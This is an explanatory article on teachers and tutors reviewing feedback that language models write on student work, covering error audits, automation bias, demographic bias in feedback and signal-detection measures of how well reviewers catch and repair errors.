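# Human review of feedback written by language models in education: do reviewers catch and repair errors?

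## What reviewing a language model's feedback involves

In human review of AI-written feedback, a teacher, teaching assistant or tutor checks the comments that a large language model (LLM) writes on student work. An LLM is the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which takes in text and produces more text. It can comment on a hundred homework answers in the time a teacher needs for a few. Some of its comments contain mistakes, and a student who is still learning the subject will have trouble noticing them. The reviewer usually knows the subject better and is supposed to find the mistakes before the student sees them.

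### From a student's answer to a delivered comment

Take an invented exercise from a first programming course. Students must write a function in the language Python that returns the average of a list of numbers, and returns 0 if the list is empty. One student hands in this:

```
def average(numbers):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, len(numbers)):
        total = total + numbers[i]
    return total / len(numbers)
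```

The code has two errors. The loop starts at 1, but Python counts list positions from 0, so the function skips the first number and returns about 4.67 instead of 6 for the list 4, 6, 8. An empty list makes the function divide by zero, which crashes the program.

The feedback system now sends the model a text prompt containing the exercise, the student's answer, instructions about the kind of comment the teacher wants and perhaps a rubric (a list of criteria for judging the work). Systems differ in how much they leave to the model. In Tutoria, the platform studied in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026), the teacher first tags the answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and the model writes the comment from a prompt that includes the tag. *LSE Principles and Guidance for AI-assisted Marking &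 Feedback* (Gordon and Walker, 2025), written for the London School of Economics (LSE), describes a lecturer with over 100 essays to mark who gives the model an anonymous summary of which criteria each student met, instead of the essays, and has it turn the summary into prose. Other systems give the model the student's work and have it find the errors, so it can misjudge the work as well as describe it badly.

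Suppose the model gets the exercise and the code, and produces this:

> You made a good start by setting the total to 0 before the loop. Your loop stops one item too early, so it misses the last number. Can you look again at where the range ends?

Feedback written by a language model is a draft until someone releases it. The reviewer can accept the draft, edit it, replace it with their own comment, or reject it and send nothing. *ValiAssist* (Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues, 2026) gave programming instructors an interface that showed each draft beside the student's code and also let them change the prompt. The process is the same for a whole class, and *REVA* (Tang, Wong and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three steps: collecting the submissions, reviewing and revising the drafts, and sending them.

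### What a draft can get wrong

The draft above is friendly, short and specific, but its diagnosis is false. The loop skips the first number and does reach the last one. The prose shows no sign of the error, because language models write just as smoothly when they are wrong.

Researchers had worked out what good feedback looks like well before LLMs arrived. John Hattie and Helen Timperley argued that it should tell students how they are doing and what to do next, and Valerie Shute argued that it should be specific and guide another attempt without giving away the answer. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) draw on both works in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*. Their own rubric for comments on short answers has five criteria: a good comment credits what is right, identifies at least one flaw if there is one, gives guidance the student can act on, keeps the answer hidden and has a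 conversational tone. The rubric has no separate criterion for accuracy. In the scoring scheme in *Improving the Validity of Automatically Generated Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by contrast, a message with an incorrect statement scores zero, however well it does on everything else.

A draft can fail by containing a false statement or by missing an error the student made. This one contains a false statement and never mentions the empty list, so it fails in both ways. A draft can also give advice that is true but useless to its reader. "Consider your edge cases" is sound advice about the empty list, but a beginner who has never met the term "edge case" can't act on it. One of the criteria in *Narrowing the Gap* (2025) is whether a novice could follow the explanation without technical jargon. Finally, a draft can reveal the answer. One that contained the corrected loop would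 be accurate and very easy to use, but would leave the student nothing to work out. These standards conflict because more precise guidance comes closer to the solution.

A single draft can also contain both correct and false statements. Chen and colleagues summarise a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5, an early model, explained the bugs in 30 student programs. Twenty-eight of the explanations identified at least one real error and 15 contained at least one false statement, so at least 13 did both. A reviewer who stops checking carefully after reading the correct part will miss the false part.

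People disagree about whether a comment must cover every error. Chen and colleagues report that some researchers score "identifies all issues" and "identifies at least one issue" as separate qualities. In *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (2025), pointing out some of the problems is considered enough, while pointing out problems that do not exist is considered especially harmful. This lenient standard seems reasonable for a beginner with six errors, who may do better with one at a time. Under it, failing to mention the empty list is not a fault, so any figure for how many faults reviewers catch depends on which standard the researchers used.

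### Repairs and misses

If comments in the course are supposed to cover both errors in the code, the draft has two faults. Its sentence about the last number is false, and it doesn't mention the empty list.

A complete repair removes every fault in the draft. The reviewer might send, "Setting the total to 0 before the loop is a good start. Now trace the loop by hand on the list 4, 6, 8. Which number does it never reach? Then try your function on an empty list." The student learns where to look for both errors but still has to fix them.

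A partial repair may fix one fault and leave another. Say the reviewer notices the mix-up and writes, "Your loop starts one item too late, so it misses the first number. Look again at where the range begins." This feedback is accurate, but after the student corrects the loop and resubmits, the program still crashes on an empty list. A reviewer can also repair only part of a single fault, for example by changing "last" to "first" but leaving the advice to look at where the range ends.

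A missed error is a fault that reaches the student in text the reviewer left unchanged. If the reviewer accepts the draft, a student who trusts it will extend the range by one. The loop will then try to read a list item that does not exist, and the program, which returned a number before the feedback, will crash.

Reviewers change drafts for reasons other than fixing faults, so an edit alone does not show that the reviewer found one. In the ValiAssist work, Tang and colleagues asked 12 instructors to write rules for correcting drafts. About a third of the 83 rules were about cutting greetings, filler and length, and about 4% were about naming or explaining the student's error. Somebody has to judge the message before and after the edit to tell whether it was repaired or only reworded. Tang, Wong and colleagues (2024) did this in *SPHERE* when they looked at how often instructors turned low-quality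 messages into high-quality ones.

The draft's failure to mention the empty list is probably harder to catch than its false sentence. A reviewer can check the false sentence against the code, but to notice the omission, they have to find the student's errors independently and then see that the draft lacks one. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a similar pattern among teaching assistants who used FeedbackWriter, a tool that suggests comments on student work. They preferred suggestions that flagged too much to suggestions that were too lenient, because they found it easier to dismiss an invented problem than to spot a real one the tool had missed.

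In the first stage of the ValiAssist study, Tang and colleagues watched ten instructors review drafts for 12 minutes each and classified 178 reviews by how the instructor used the student's code. In 58% of the reviews, the instructor went back and forth between the draft and the code. In 12%, the instructor worked through the code first and then judged the draft against it. In the other 30%, the instructor dealt with the draft without touching the code, but may have read it without clicking, since both texts were on screen together. An instructor who skipped the code could not tell what the draft had left out. Instructors who checked the code did find omissions, and one rewrote drafts that "did not point out the key mistake they made."

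Checking the feedback is tiring. Tang and colleagues write in the REVA paper that the instructor has to work out what a student was trying to do, what went wrong and what guidance would help, and then do it again for the next student, whose code may have nothing in common with the last.

### Reading conversations afterwards, and checking marks

The kinds of review described so far happen before the student sees the comment. Some courses instead let students talk to an AI system directly and have staff read the conversations later. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors who did this on a university statistics course. Each tutor read anonymised logs of students' chats with a learning assistant and commented on the assistant's behaviour in at least five conversations a week. By the time a tutor found a wrong explanation,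 a student had already read it. This kind of review can still improve the system's later behaviour if somebody acts on the comments, and it can cover far more conversations than anyone could approve one by one.

Faas and colleagues distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve each output before it goes out, from a human "on the loop", who stands outside the process and can correct it. They argue that requiring approval does not guarantee oversight, because a person can approve every output as a matter of routine, which critics call rubber-stamping.

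A mark is a single number or letter, so a reviewer can check it by marking the work independently and comparing the results. This is harder with a written comment, which makes several claims, because two excellent comments on the same code might not share a sentence. A system can also give the right mark with a wrong comment, as when it correctly labels the averaging function "incorrect" but its explanation sends the student to the wrong end of the loop. Institutions tend to restrict the use of AI more tightly for marks than for comments. Under the LSE guidance, staff may use AI to draft comments but must decide the marks entirely themselves. Williamson notes in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the English exams regulator Ofqual, that using AI as the only means of deciding a student's mark would break the regulator's rules.

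### Who reviews, and why institutions rely on it

Reviewers range from schoolteachers and lecturers to students a few years ahead of the ones they help. The eight statistics tutors were advanced students, and only half had tutored before. Some reviewers wrote the exercise and know which misunderstanding it tests, while others first see it the same week as the class.

Language models make mistakes, and the LSE guidance cites this as a reason for human oversight at every stage. A correct comment may also need changing if it relies on a technique the course has not taught yet or conflicts with what the teacher is trying to get students to do. Faas and colleagues add two other reasons for review: a duty of care towards students, which still applies when software writes the feedback, and, in some cases, the law. England's Department for Education accepts AI marking for low-stakes work such as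 quizzes and homework, provided teachers check the results, according to the BBC's *Teachers can use AI to save time on marking, new guidance says*.

This relies heavily on the reviewer. Borchers and colleagues call teachers gatekeepers, but warn against assuming that their changes always improve a draft, since teachers can also hold mistaken beliefs, such as the theory of "learning styles". Schools adopt these tools largely to save time, and careful review uses up the time saved. Williamson raises the same problem with marking, where it is hard to add human review without losing the efficiency that made AI attractive.

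### Automation bias and over-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. Over-reliance means acting on that output when it is wrong. The European Union's AI Act names automation bias in its article on human oversight, and automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025).

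The idea comes from aviation. As cockpits gained computers that planned routes and detected faults, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots who used automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that they relied on the cues instead of checking for themselves. This leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the machine did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it. With the averaging function, a reviewer makes an omission error by overlooking the empty list because the draft never mentions it, and a commission error by accepting the false claim that the loop misses the last number, even though the code is there to check.

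An experiment that Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation* shows how strong the effect can be. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to track a target, watch gauges and respond to 100 events. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. It gave wrong instructions on six other occasions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. They even guessed that its instructions were only about 82% accurate, when the true figure was 94%.

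Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84. The aid helped on most events and hurt on the ones where it failed. LLM drafts could plausibly have the same effect, raising the average quality of comments while letting through particular errors that a teacher writing from scratch would never have made. This is a guess from a rather distant case, since the students' task involved steering with a joystick rather than reviewing homework.

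Telling people that they are responsible may not be enough to prevent this. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots formally accountable for their performance and found no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis of the data, and those pilots may already have been more careful. More distrust doesn't always help either. Parasuraman and Riley class over-reliance as misuse of automation, but they also describe disuse, in which people neglect a useful system, often because it has raised too many false alarms. Similarly, a teacher who has seen a few bad drafts of feedback may start rewriting good ones.

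Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because several different mechanisms can make people miss errors, and the word implies only one, too much trust in the machine. It therefore makes training look like the natural remedy. A tutor who sends the draft without a warning about the empty list may have trusted the model, but may also have had forty more drafts to get through, or not have known that an empty list was a problem.

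## Audits of unreviewed feedback: how often it is wrong and what errors cost students

How much a reviewer has to catch depends on how often the model is wrong. Researchers measure this with audits, in which experts read the feedback exactly as the model wrote it and count the errors. Reported error rates range from a few per cent to 50 per cent or more.

### The Munich mock exam

*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) audits feedback from an introductory statistics course at the University of Munich. In January 2024, 70 students took a 38-question mock exam on an online platform. For each answer, the platform gave GPT-4 the question, the student's answer, the marking guidelines and the lecturers' correct solution. No one reviewed GPT-4's comments before the students read them.

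This produced 2,389 messages. The researcher who marks the course's real exam read them all and flagged anything that might mislead or confuse a first-semester student, including single wrong words. A second researcher then checked the flagged messages. They found errors in 167 messages, or about 7%. The true number may be a little higher, because the second researcher did not check messages the first had not flagged.

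With an error rate of 7% and about 34 messages per student, the average student read more than two messages that contained an error. GPT-4 also did worse where students needed it more, with errors in about 11% of its messages about wrong answers and under 3% of those about right ones. Explaining a wrong answer means working out what the student did, which is harder than confirming a right answer with the solution to hand.

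Six errors came up repeatedly and account for about 60% of the flawed messages.

| Error | Messages | Example | What a reviewer would have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses data from an earlier question | 34 | Accuses a student of using "the wrong table" when the student used the right one | The exam question |
| Treats a yes/no variable as a count | 30 | Enters 2 for a household with two children, although the variable only records whether there are any | How the exam defines the variable |
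| Shows one formula and explains another | 14 | Prints the short formula for chi-squared, a measure of whether two categories are related, but describes the long method | The message itself, knowing both methods |
| Rejects a right answer over its unit | 10 | Marks 0.3021 euros as wrong because the solution has "30 cents" | The student's answer and the solution |
| Confuses ordinal and nominal variables | 8 | Allows a median for nominal data, whose categories have no order | Their own knowledge of statistics |
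| Blurs two kinds of correlation | 6 | Limits Spearman's correlation to continuous variables, although it also works for ranks | Their own knowledge of statistics |

GPT-4's other errors included adding birds and fish to a question about owning dogs and cats, inserting a stray sentence about disability support services, and dropping English words into German text. The model also marked some students wrong for using a fallback value that the exam provided for anyone stuck on the previous part.

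Herklotz and colleagues sort the errors by how easily a student would notice them. They expect most students to recognise a rejected right answer or a garbled word, and worry more about fluent explanations that get a concept wrong. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) makes a distinction that is more useful to reviewers, between feedback that conflicts with the material the model received, with itself, or with the facts of the subject. A reviewer who reads only the feedback can catch a contradiction within it, but needs the exam paper to see that GPT-4 used the wrong table. To catch the errors about variables and correlations, a reviewer needs to know statistics but doesn't need to calculate anything.

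So a reviewer with the right knowledge and the exam paper could probably spot most of these errors without reworking the problem. The error with the yes/no variable is harder to spot. In the example that Herklotz and colleagues print, GPT-4 multiplies a coefficient by 2 and gives the right answer, 945.36 euros, but the formula as written comes to 878.64. A reviewer who compares only the final figure with the solution will approve the message, and the student will learn the wrong method.

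The errors also clustered by question. Thirteen of the 38 questions produced no errors, and the two most common errors each came from a single question. A reviewer who found one of these errors could check for it in every other answer to that question, which is a reason to review question by question instead of student by student.

### Why the rates differ so much

The error rate can vary greatly depending on what researchers count as an error. Of GPT-3.5's explanations of 30 faulty student programs, 7% failed to identify any real error and 50% contained false statements. Chen and colleagues report that only ten were completely correct with nothing left out, which makes the failure rate 67% by the strictest standard. The Munich researchers used a broad definition, and their own 7% error rate would be lower if it excluded clumsy wording.

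Error rates also depend on the task. Chen and colleagues also describe a test on concurrent programming, in which parts of a program run at the same time and can interfere with each other. Two models found only about half of students' errors in coordinating those parts. In *The Promise and Limits of LLMs in Constructing Proofs and Hints* (2025), a model wrote hints for 1,050 points at which students had paused in a logic proof, and 75% of the hints were accurate. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026), a model wrote test cases, which are inputs meant to expose a student's bug. Of these, 66% worked, 24% were wrong, since even the correct solution failed them, and 10% exposed nothing.

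Essays have no answer key, so auditors often rely on readers' opinions. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* cites an experiment in which students received comments on their academic writing without knowing who had written them. They rejected more than 40% of the AI's comments and fewer than 20% of their instructors'. The gap suggests that the AI's comments were less useful, but the rejection rate isn't an error rate, because students sometimes turn down good advice. In physics, Herklotz and colleagues cite work by Wan and Chen in which experts thought a third of the AI feedback needed major revision or a complete rewrite.

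Giving the model the correct answer often helps. In *How Good is ChatGPT in Giving Adaptive Guidance Using Knowledge Graphs* (2024), experts rated all of GPT-4's answers on a set of algebra questions as correct when it had the standard solution, but it got them wrong without it. The solution helps less when there are several good ways to answer, and it caused some of the Munich errors. For example, GPT-4 rejected 0.3021 euros because the lecturers had written "30 cents".

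Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026) tested language models' feedback on logic proofs in *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*. They took 516 unfinished proofs from a university tutoring system and had seven models each write a next step as a student would. The models then gave feedback and labelled each step as the best available, valid but roundabout, or wrong. The researchers had mapped every valid step in advance, so they could check all 10,836 labels.

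The models judged the best steps almost perfectly, but they often rejected steps that were valid but roundabout and often accepted wrong ones. Giving them the full solution did not fix this, and neither did having a model check an earlier round of feedback. A solution shows one route through a proof, so comparing a student's step with it gives little evidence about whether a step outside that route is valid.

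Yasir and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from the models' architecture, not from the information they receive. That conclusion seems too strong for a test of seven models from 2024 and 2025. The test may also understate how well the models would catch real students' wrong steps, because each model judged steps it had produced itself, and a model is likely to approve its own mistakes.

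Older models made many more plain mathematical errors. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, describes a 2024 study by Pardos and Bhandari in which ChatGPT got 47% of intermediate algebra problems wrong. The researchers then asked it each question repeatedly and kept the most common answer, which cut the error rate to 2%. In statistics, the same method only cut the rate from 29% to 13%. In *MathEDU* (2025), GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 often skipped steps or miscalculated, while the newer o1-mini made fewer errors but wrote at length.

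None of these audits covers a model released in 2026, so the error rate of current feedback is unknown. The Munich exam used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and the audits published in 2026 tested models from 2024 and 2025. The rate is probably much lower now where errors came from bad arithmetic or weak reasoning, because models have improved so much at mathematics. It is less clear that a stronger model would accept 0.3021 euros when the lecturers' solution is "30 cents", because part of that problem is in the solution.

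Course material also keeps changing. Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues (2026) found in *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* that GPT-4o gave worse hints on web technologies released after its training data ended. A newer model would know those technologies but could have the same trouble with later ones.

### Omissions, vagueness, length and bias

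Feedback can contain no false statements and still need repair. Mihaylova and colleagues let students vote on each hint, then examined those voted "Poor". Twelve of these hints described a problem that the code did not have. In seven, GPT-4o found nothing wrong even though the code had failed its tests, and in four it missed the real problem. The students could see the test results, which made wrong hints easier to spot. A bad hint that a student believed would not show up in the votes.

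In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, the main fault in the 442 text messages examined was general debugging advice unconnected to what the student had written. Few messages placed the error in the wrong part of the code, and none gave away a solution. However, GPT-4.1, another language model, judged the messages, and it may overlook the same things as the model that wrote them. Models are more likely to reveal solutions when their instructions lack detailed rubrics and examples of good feedback, according to the research reviewed in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*.

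Long feedback can obscure the most important point. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) recommends focusing on the student's main conceptual problem, even when there are several real errors, and stating uncertainty when the system can't determine whether a solution is right.

An experiment in the web course provides some evidence for shorter feedback. Mihaylova and colleagues randomly varied the kind of hint that students received. Students who got a hint about a single problem reached a correct solution in about 19% less time than those who saw only the usual error messages. Students whose hints explained up to three problems took about 11% less time. The single-problem hints did less to reduce the number of attempts, though, presumably because students fixed one problem, resubmitted and met the next. Every format worked better than no hints, even though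 some hints contained errors.

Reviewers can see when draft feedback is vague or too long, but bias is much harder to see because it only appears when somebody compares the feedback that different students receive.

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on the same 600 essays by eighth-graders, changing only the description of the student in the prompt. When the description said the student belonged to a racial minority, had a disability or was still learning English, the models often gave more praise and less substantive criticism. Names associated with a race or gender had smaller and less consistent effects. Teachers could therefore reduce the problem by leaving such descriptions out of the prompt.

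That won't help if the essay itself contains the cue. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, swapped gendered words in student essays, turning "he" into "she" and "Cowboys" into "Cowgirls". Six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then commented on both versions. The researchers converted each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the distance between the lists. Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback of all six models by a small to medium amount.

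Changing female words to male ones had no clear effect, which is puzzling because both swaps should have changed the feedback if the models simply treated male and female wording differently. Du and colleagues connect the result to earlier findings that models treat male forms as the default. Differences between the essays may also have contributed, since each swap used a different set of 300 essays.

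Du and colleagues also read samples of the feedback, because a measured distance does not show which student got the better comment. When the prompt gave the student's gender, they found more direct instructions for girls, such as "Avoid overly complex sentences", and more optional suggestions for boys. Their counts differed only slightly. GPT-4o mini used 28 expressions that supported the student's independence per 100 words for boys and 27.1 for girls. Stating a gender had no significant effect on three of the six models.

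Any one of these comments could look fine to a reviewer. Reviewers may also have the same tendencies as the models. Tan and colleagues cite research in which teachers, especially white teachers, praised minority students too much and held back useful criticism.

### What errors cost students

Students can sometimes learn despite wrong feedback, particularly if they can tell that it is wrong. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, tested this in a preregistered trial with 252 learners, who each worked on twelve mathematics problems. They randomly assigned the learners to receive accurate LLM feedback, feedback with an error in every message, feedback that was wrong half the time, or no feedback. Learners answered the same questions before and after, and the researchers measured learning by the improvement in their scores.

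Learners whose feedback was always accurate improved more than those who received none, and so did learners whose feedback was always wrong. The always-wrong group also spent more time on the problems and reported more confusion than the group without feedback. The more errors the feedback contained, the less accurate learners thought it was, and those who already knew more mathematics were better at recognising bad feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners in the always-wrong group noticed the errors and thought harder about the problems as a result. The published summary gives contradictory results on whether learners found the faulty feedback useful.

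The trial doesn't show that missed errors are harmless. Students who get one wrong message after another soon have reason to distrust them all. Students whose teacher has reviewed the feedback have less reason to, since most of it is sound and the teacher has apparently approved it. No group in the trial was in that position. The closest was the group with errors in half its messages, which was also the only group with feedback for which the researchers did not report a significant gain. This result doesn't establish that mixed feedback is worse than feedback that is always wrong, but it doesn't support the idea that a few errors do less damage than many.

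Other evidence suggests that learners seldom notice errors. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied people learning a science or technology subject online with a chatbot that sometimes gave them false information. According to Stevens News, from the Stevens Institute of Technology, learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, even though they could look up the answers and had an incentive to report errors. Learners who encountered errors answered 25% to 30% of the practice problems correctly, compared with 60% to 66% for those who did not.

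This is a much worse outcome than in the mathematics trial. The mathematics learners may have done better because they had already attempted the problems and could compare the feedback with their own work, while people who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may have nothing to compare its answers with. In a follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) attribute missed errors to too much trust, mental overload and a preference for quick results.

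How much a missed error harms a student therefore depends heavily on whether the student discovers it. A beginner who follows the false advice to extend the averaging loop by one will see the program crash. If the feedback had approved the loop instead, the student would have had no reason to look at it again. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites 2023 research by Li, Hsu and colleagues, which found that telling students a wrong answer was right was especially harmful because they found this kind of error harder to detect. A reviewer who can't check everything would probably do the most good by first checking messages that approve a student's work or explain a concept, especially when the student is struggling.

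## How detection and repair are measured

In the Munich mock exam, 7% of the model's drafts were flawed. The share still flawed after a review depends on how many faults the reviewer notices and how many of those they fix. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) likewise divide human oversight into monitoring a system and intervening when something is wrong. They warn that overseers can also introduce errors, so a study has to count the sound drafts that reviewers spoil.

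Suppose a hypothetical reviewer checks 1,000 drafts, of which 70 are flawed. The reviewer notices the fault in 42 of the flawed drafts, and also edits 93 of the 930 sound ones, mistakenly believing they contain errors.

### Telling flawed drafts from sound ones

The detection rate, H (for "hit rate"), is the share of flawed drafts that the reviewer flags, edits or rejects because of the fault. Here H is 42 out of 70, or 60%. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound drafts that the reviewer treats as flawed. Here F is 93 out of 930, or 10%.

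Neither rate means much alone, because someone who rejected every draft would catch all 70 flawed ones without telling them apart from the rest. A single accuracy score is even more misleading. The invented reviewer judges 879 of the 1,000 drafts correctly, while someone who accepted them all unread would judge 930 correctly and catch none of the flawed ones.

Psychologists handle this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes". Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who check AI output. The theory assumes that each draft seems wrong to the reviewer to some degree, which can be placed on a scale. Sound drafts form a bell curve on this scale, because some read oddly and seem more wrong than others. Flawed drafts form a second bell curve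 of the same width, higher on the scale. The reviewer picks a point on the scale and treats every draft above it as flawed.

To get from H and F to the two curves, researchers use a function called z, which turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve (one with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). z(H) is the point that has a share H of the curve below it, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the two formulas:

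d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The first, d', is the reviewer's sensitivity. It equals the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains. A reviewer with a d' of 0 can't tell flawed drafts from sound ones. The second, c, is the criterion, the point beyond which the reviewer calls a draft flawed, measured from halfway between the curves. A reviewer with a positive c needs more evidence to call a draft flawed than one with a negative c.

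For the invented reviewer, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, which gives a d' of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.5. That d' is believable, since people who sorted phishing emails from genuine ones in *The Geometry of Suspicion* had an average d' of 1.62.

In their own experiment, Benk and Miller showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, and others had advice from GPT-4 that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and d' did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was there, a difference that an accuracy score can hide. People who knew more about this kind of puzzle had a higher d', but their criterion was no different. A "hit" in this experiment meant finding a theme, not catching a mistake by GPT-4, so we can't tell from the results how many errors a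 teacher would catch.

A high detection rate can also mislead, because a reviewer who catches nearly every error may also reject correct work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, half of which contained an error the researchers had planted. The models caught over 99% of the errors. But when a recommendation came with a long account of how carefully someone had verified it, the model most prone to rejecting recommendations rejected 96% of the correct ones, up from 58% without such an account. People may react to a long explanation quite differently, but H alone doesn't show how much correct work they reject either.

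Chen, Zheng and colleagues also checked whether the requirement cited in each rejection was the one the recommendation had violated, and in 98% of rejections it was. Studies of human reviewers need a similar check for both H and F, because teachers also edit drafts for style.

### Adding repair

Reviewers who notice an error can't always fix it. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* describes an experiment by Hacker and colleagues that scored detection and correction separately. Readers were better at both detecting and correcting spelling mistakes than errors of meaning, which are usually the errors that matter most in feedback.

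Three more quantities are needed to work out what students receive. Let p be the share of drafts that are flawed, r the share of detected flawed drafts that the reviewer repairs completely, and n the share of needless edits that put a fault into a sound draft. Then:

residual error rate = p(1 − Hr) + (1 − p)Fn

Hr is the share of flawed drafts that the reviewer notices and completely repairs. The first term therefore covers the flawed drafts that stay flawed, and the second covers sound drafts that the reviewer makes flawed.

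Suppose the invented reviewer completely repairs 70% of the flawed drafts they notice, and 5% of their needless edits introduce a fault. Of the 70 flawed drafts, the reviewer misses 28, completely repairs about 29 and partly repairs about 13. The 93 needless edits create about 5 new faults. About 45 of the 1,000 messages are therefore flawed when sent (28 + 12.6 + 4.65 before rounding).

Review has therefore cut the error rate from 7% to about 4.5%. In more than a quarter of the messages that are still flawed, the reviewer saw the problem but did not fully fix it. A study that measured only detection would count these cases as successes.

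The criterion also matters. The reviewers in this table, also invented, have the same d' (about 1.5), r and n, and differ only in how readily they flag feedback as wrong.

| Reviewer | F | H | c | Drafts edited | Flawed messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 2% | 30% | 1.3 | 40 | 56 |
| As in the example | 10% | 60% | 0.5 | 135 | 45 |
| Suspicious | 30% | 84% | −0.2 | 338 | 43 |

The suspicious reviewer makes about 200 more edits than the one in the example but prevents only two or three more flawed messages. If 10% of needless edits introduced a fault instead of 5%, the suspicious reviewer would do worse than the other, with 57 flawed messages against 50. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical therefore helps only if few of their needless edits introduce faults.

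Failed repairs can also do more damage than the formula implies. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food benefits, uses separate rates for detection and correction. When the simulation combined AI flags with ordinary human review, failed corrections did more harm than missed flags, because only unflagged cases could still get an ordinary review. Something similar could happen in a course where a second person checks only unedited messages.

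The formula weights all faults equally, however much harm they do. It also assumes that every draft leads to a message, so a study in which reviewers can choose not to send one has to count those cases separately.

Partial repair is easier to measure in marks than in written comments, which have no numerical scale. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* measures the distance between the mark after review and an objective rating, so a reviewer who corrects half of an error gets half the credit.

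### Acceptance rates, edit counts and confidence

Software can record how often reviewers send a draft unchanged, so this acceptance rate is much easier to collect than H or r. The invented reviewer accepts 86.5% of drafts. Suppose a colleague edits 135 drafts picked at random, and repairs and spoils them at the same rates as this reviewer. The colleague also accepts 86.5% but sends about 70 flawed messages, as many as if nobody had reviewed anything. The acceptance rate also rises when the model improves, even if the reviewer has stopped reading. The rate is a poor target too, and Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity goals can reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

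Counting edits doesn't solve the problem, because the share that fall on flawed drafts depends on how common flawed drafts are. Only 42 of the invented reviewer's 135 edits, or 31%, fall on flawed drafts. Sound drafts outnumber flawed ones by 13 to 1, so the reviewer edits more sound drafts than flawed ones even with a false-alarm rate of only 10%. If half the drafts were flawed, 86% of the same reviewer's edits would fall on flawed drafts.

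Automated tools have the same difficulty. *HALLMARK* (2026) examined programs that look for references invented by language models. If 2% of references are fake, even the best programs raise 6 to 10 flags for each fake they catch.

Edit size is no better as a measure, since a reviewer can correct a false diagnosis by changing one word or delete a dozen words without repairing anything.

Researchers also can't rely on asking reviewers how well they did, because a reviewer who misses an error will feel as confident in that draft as in a sound one. General attitudes are a weak guide too. In the marking experiment mentioned above, reported by Dolan (2026) in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, teachers who said they distrusted AI still accepted wrong marks.

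### Who decides what counts as flawed

All of these measures depend on knowing which drafts are flawed, and experts often disagree. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026) asked four English teachers, each with at least nine years' experience, to rate 581 automated comments on students' essays. The teachers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.65 on whether a comment was factually correct, 0.45 on its overall quality and 0.04 on whether the student would understand it.

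Some of this disagreement is an artefact of the measure. The teachers thought nearly every comment told the student what to do, yet alpha for this criterion was about zero, because they rarely objected and did not object to the same comments. But some of the disagreement seems real. When the teachers went back over disputed comments, in some cases each stood by their rating and gave a reason. They agreed least about what weaker learners of English would understand, and these students may most need comments they can follow.

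Disagreement like this can greatly change a reviewer's score. Suppose the expert who sets the standard identifies all 70 flawed drafts in the invented example but also marks 3% of the sound ones, or 28 drafts, as flawed. The reviewer has little reason to object to those 28 and edits about three of them. The reviewer now appears to have caught 45 of 98 flawed drafts, and H falls from 60% to 46% although the reviewer's work is the same. A small error in the standard has a large effect because so few drafts are flawed.

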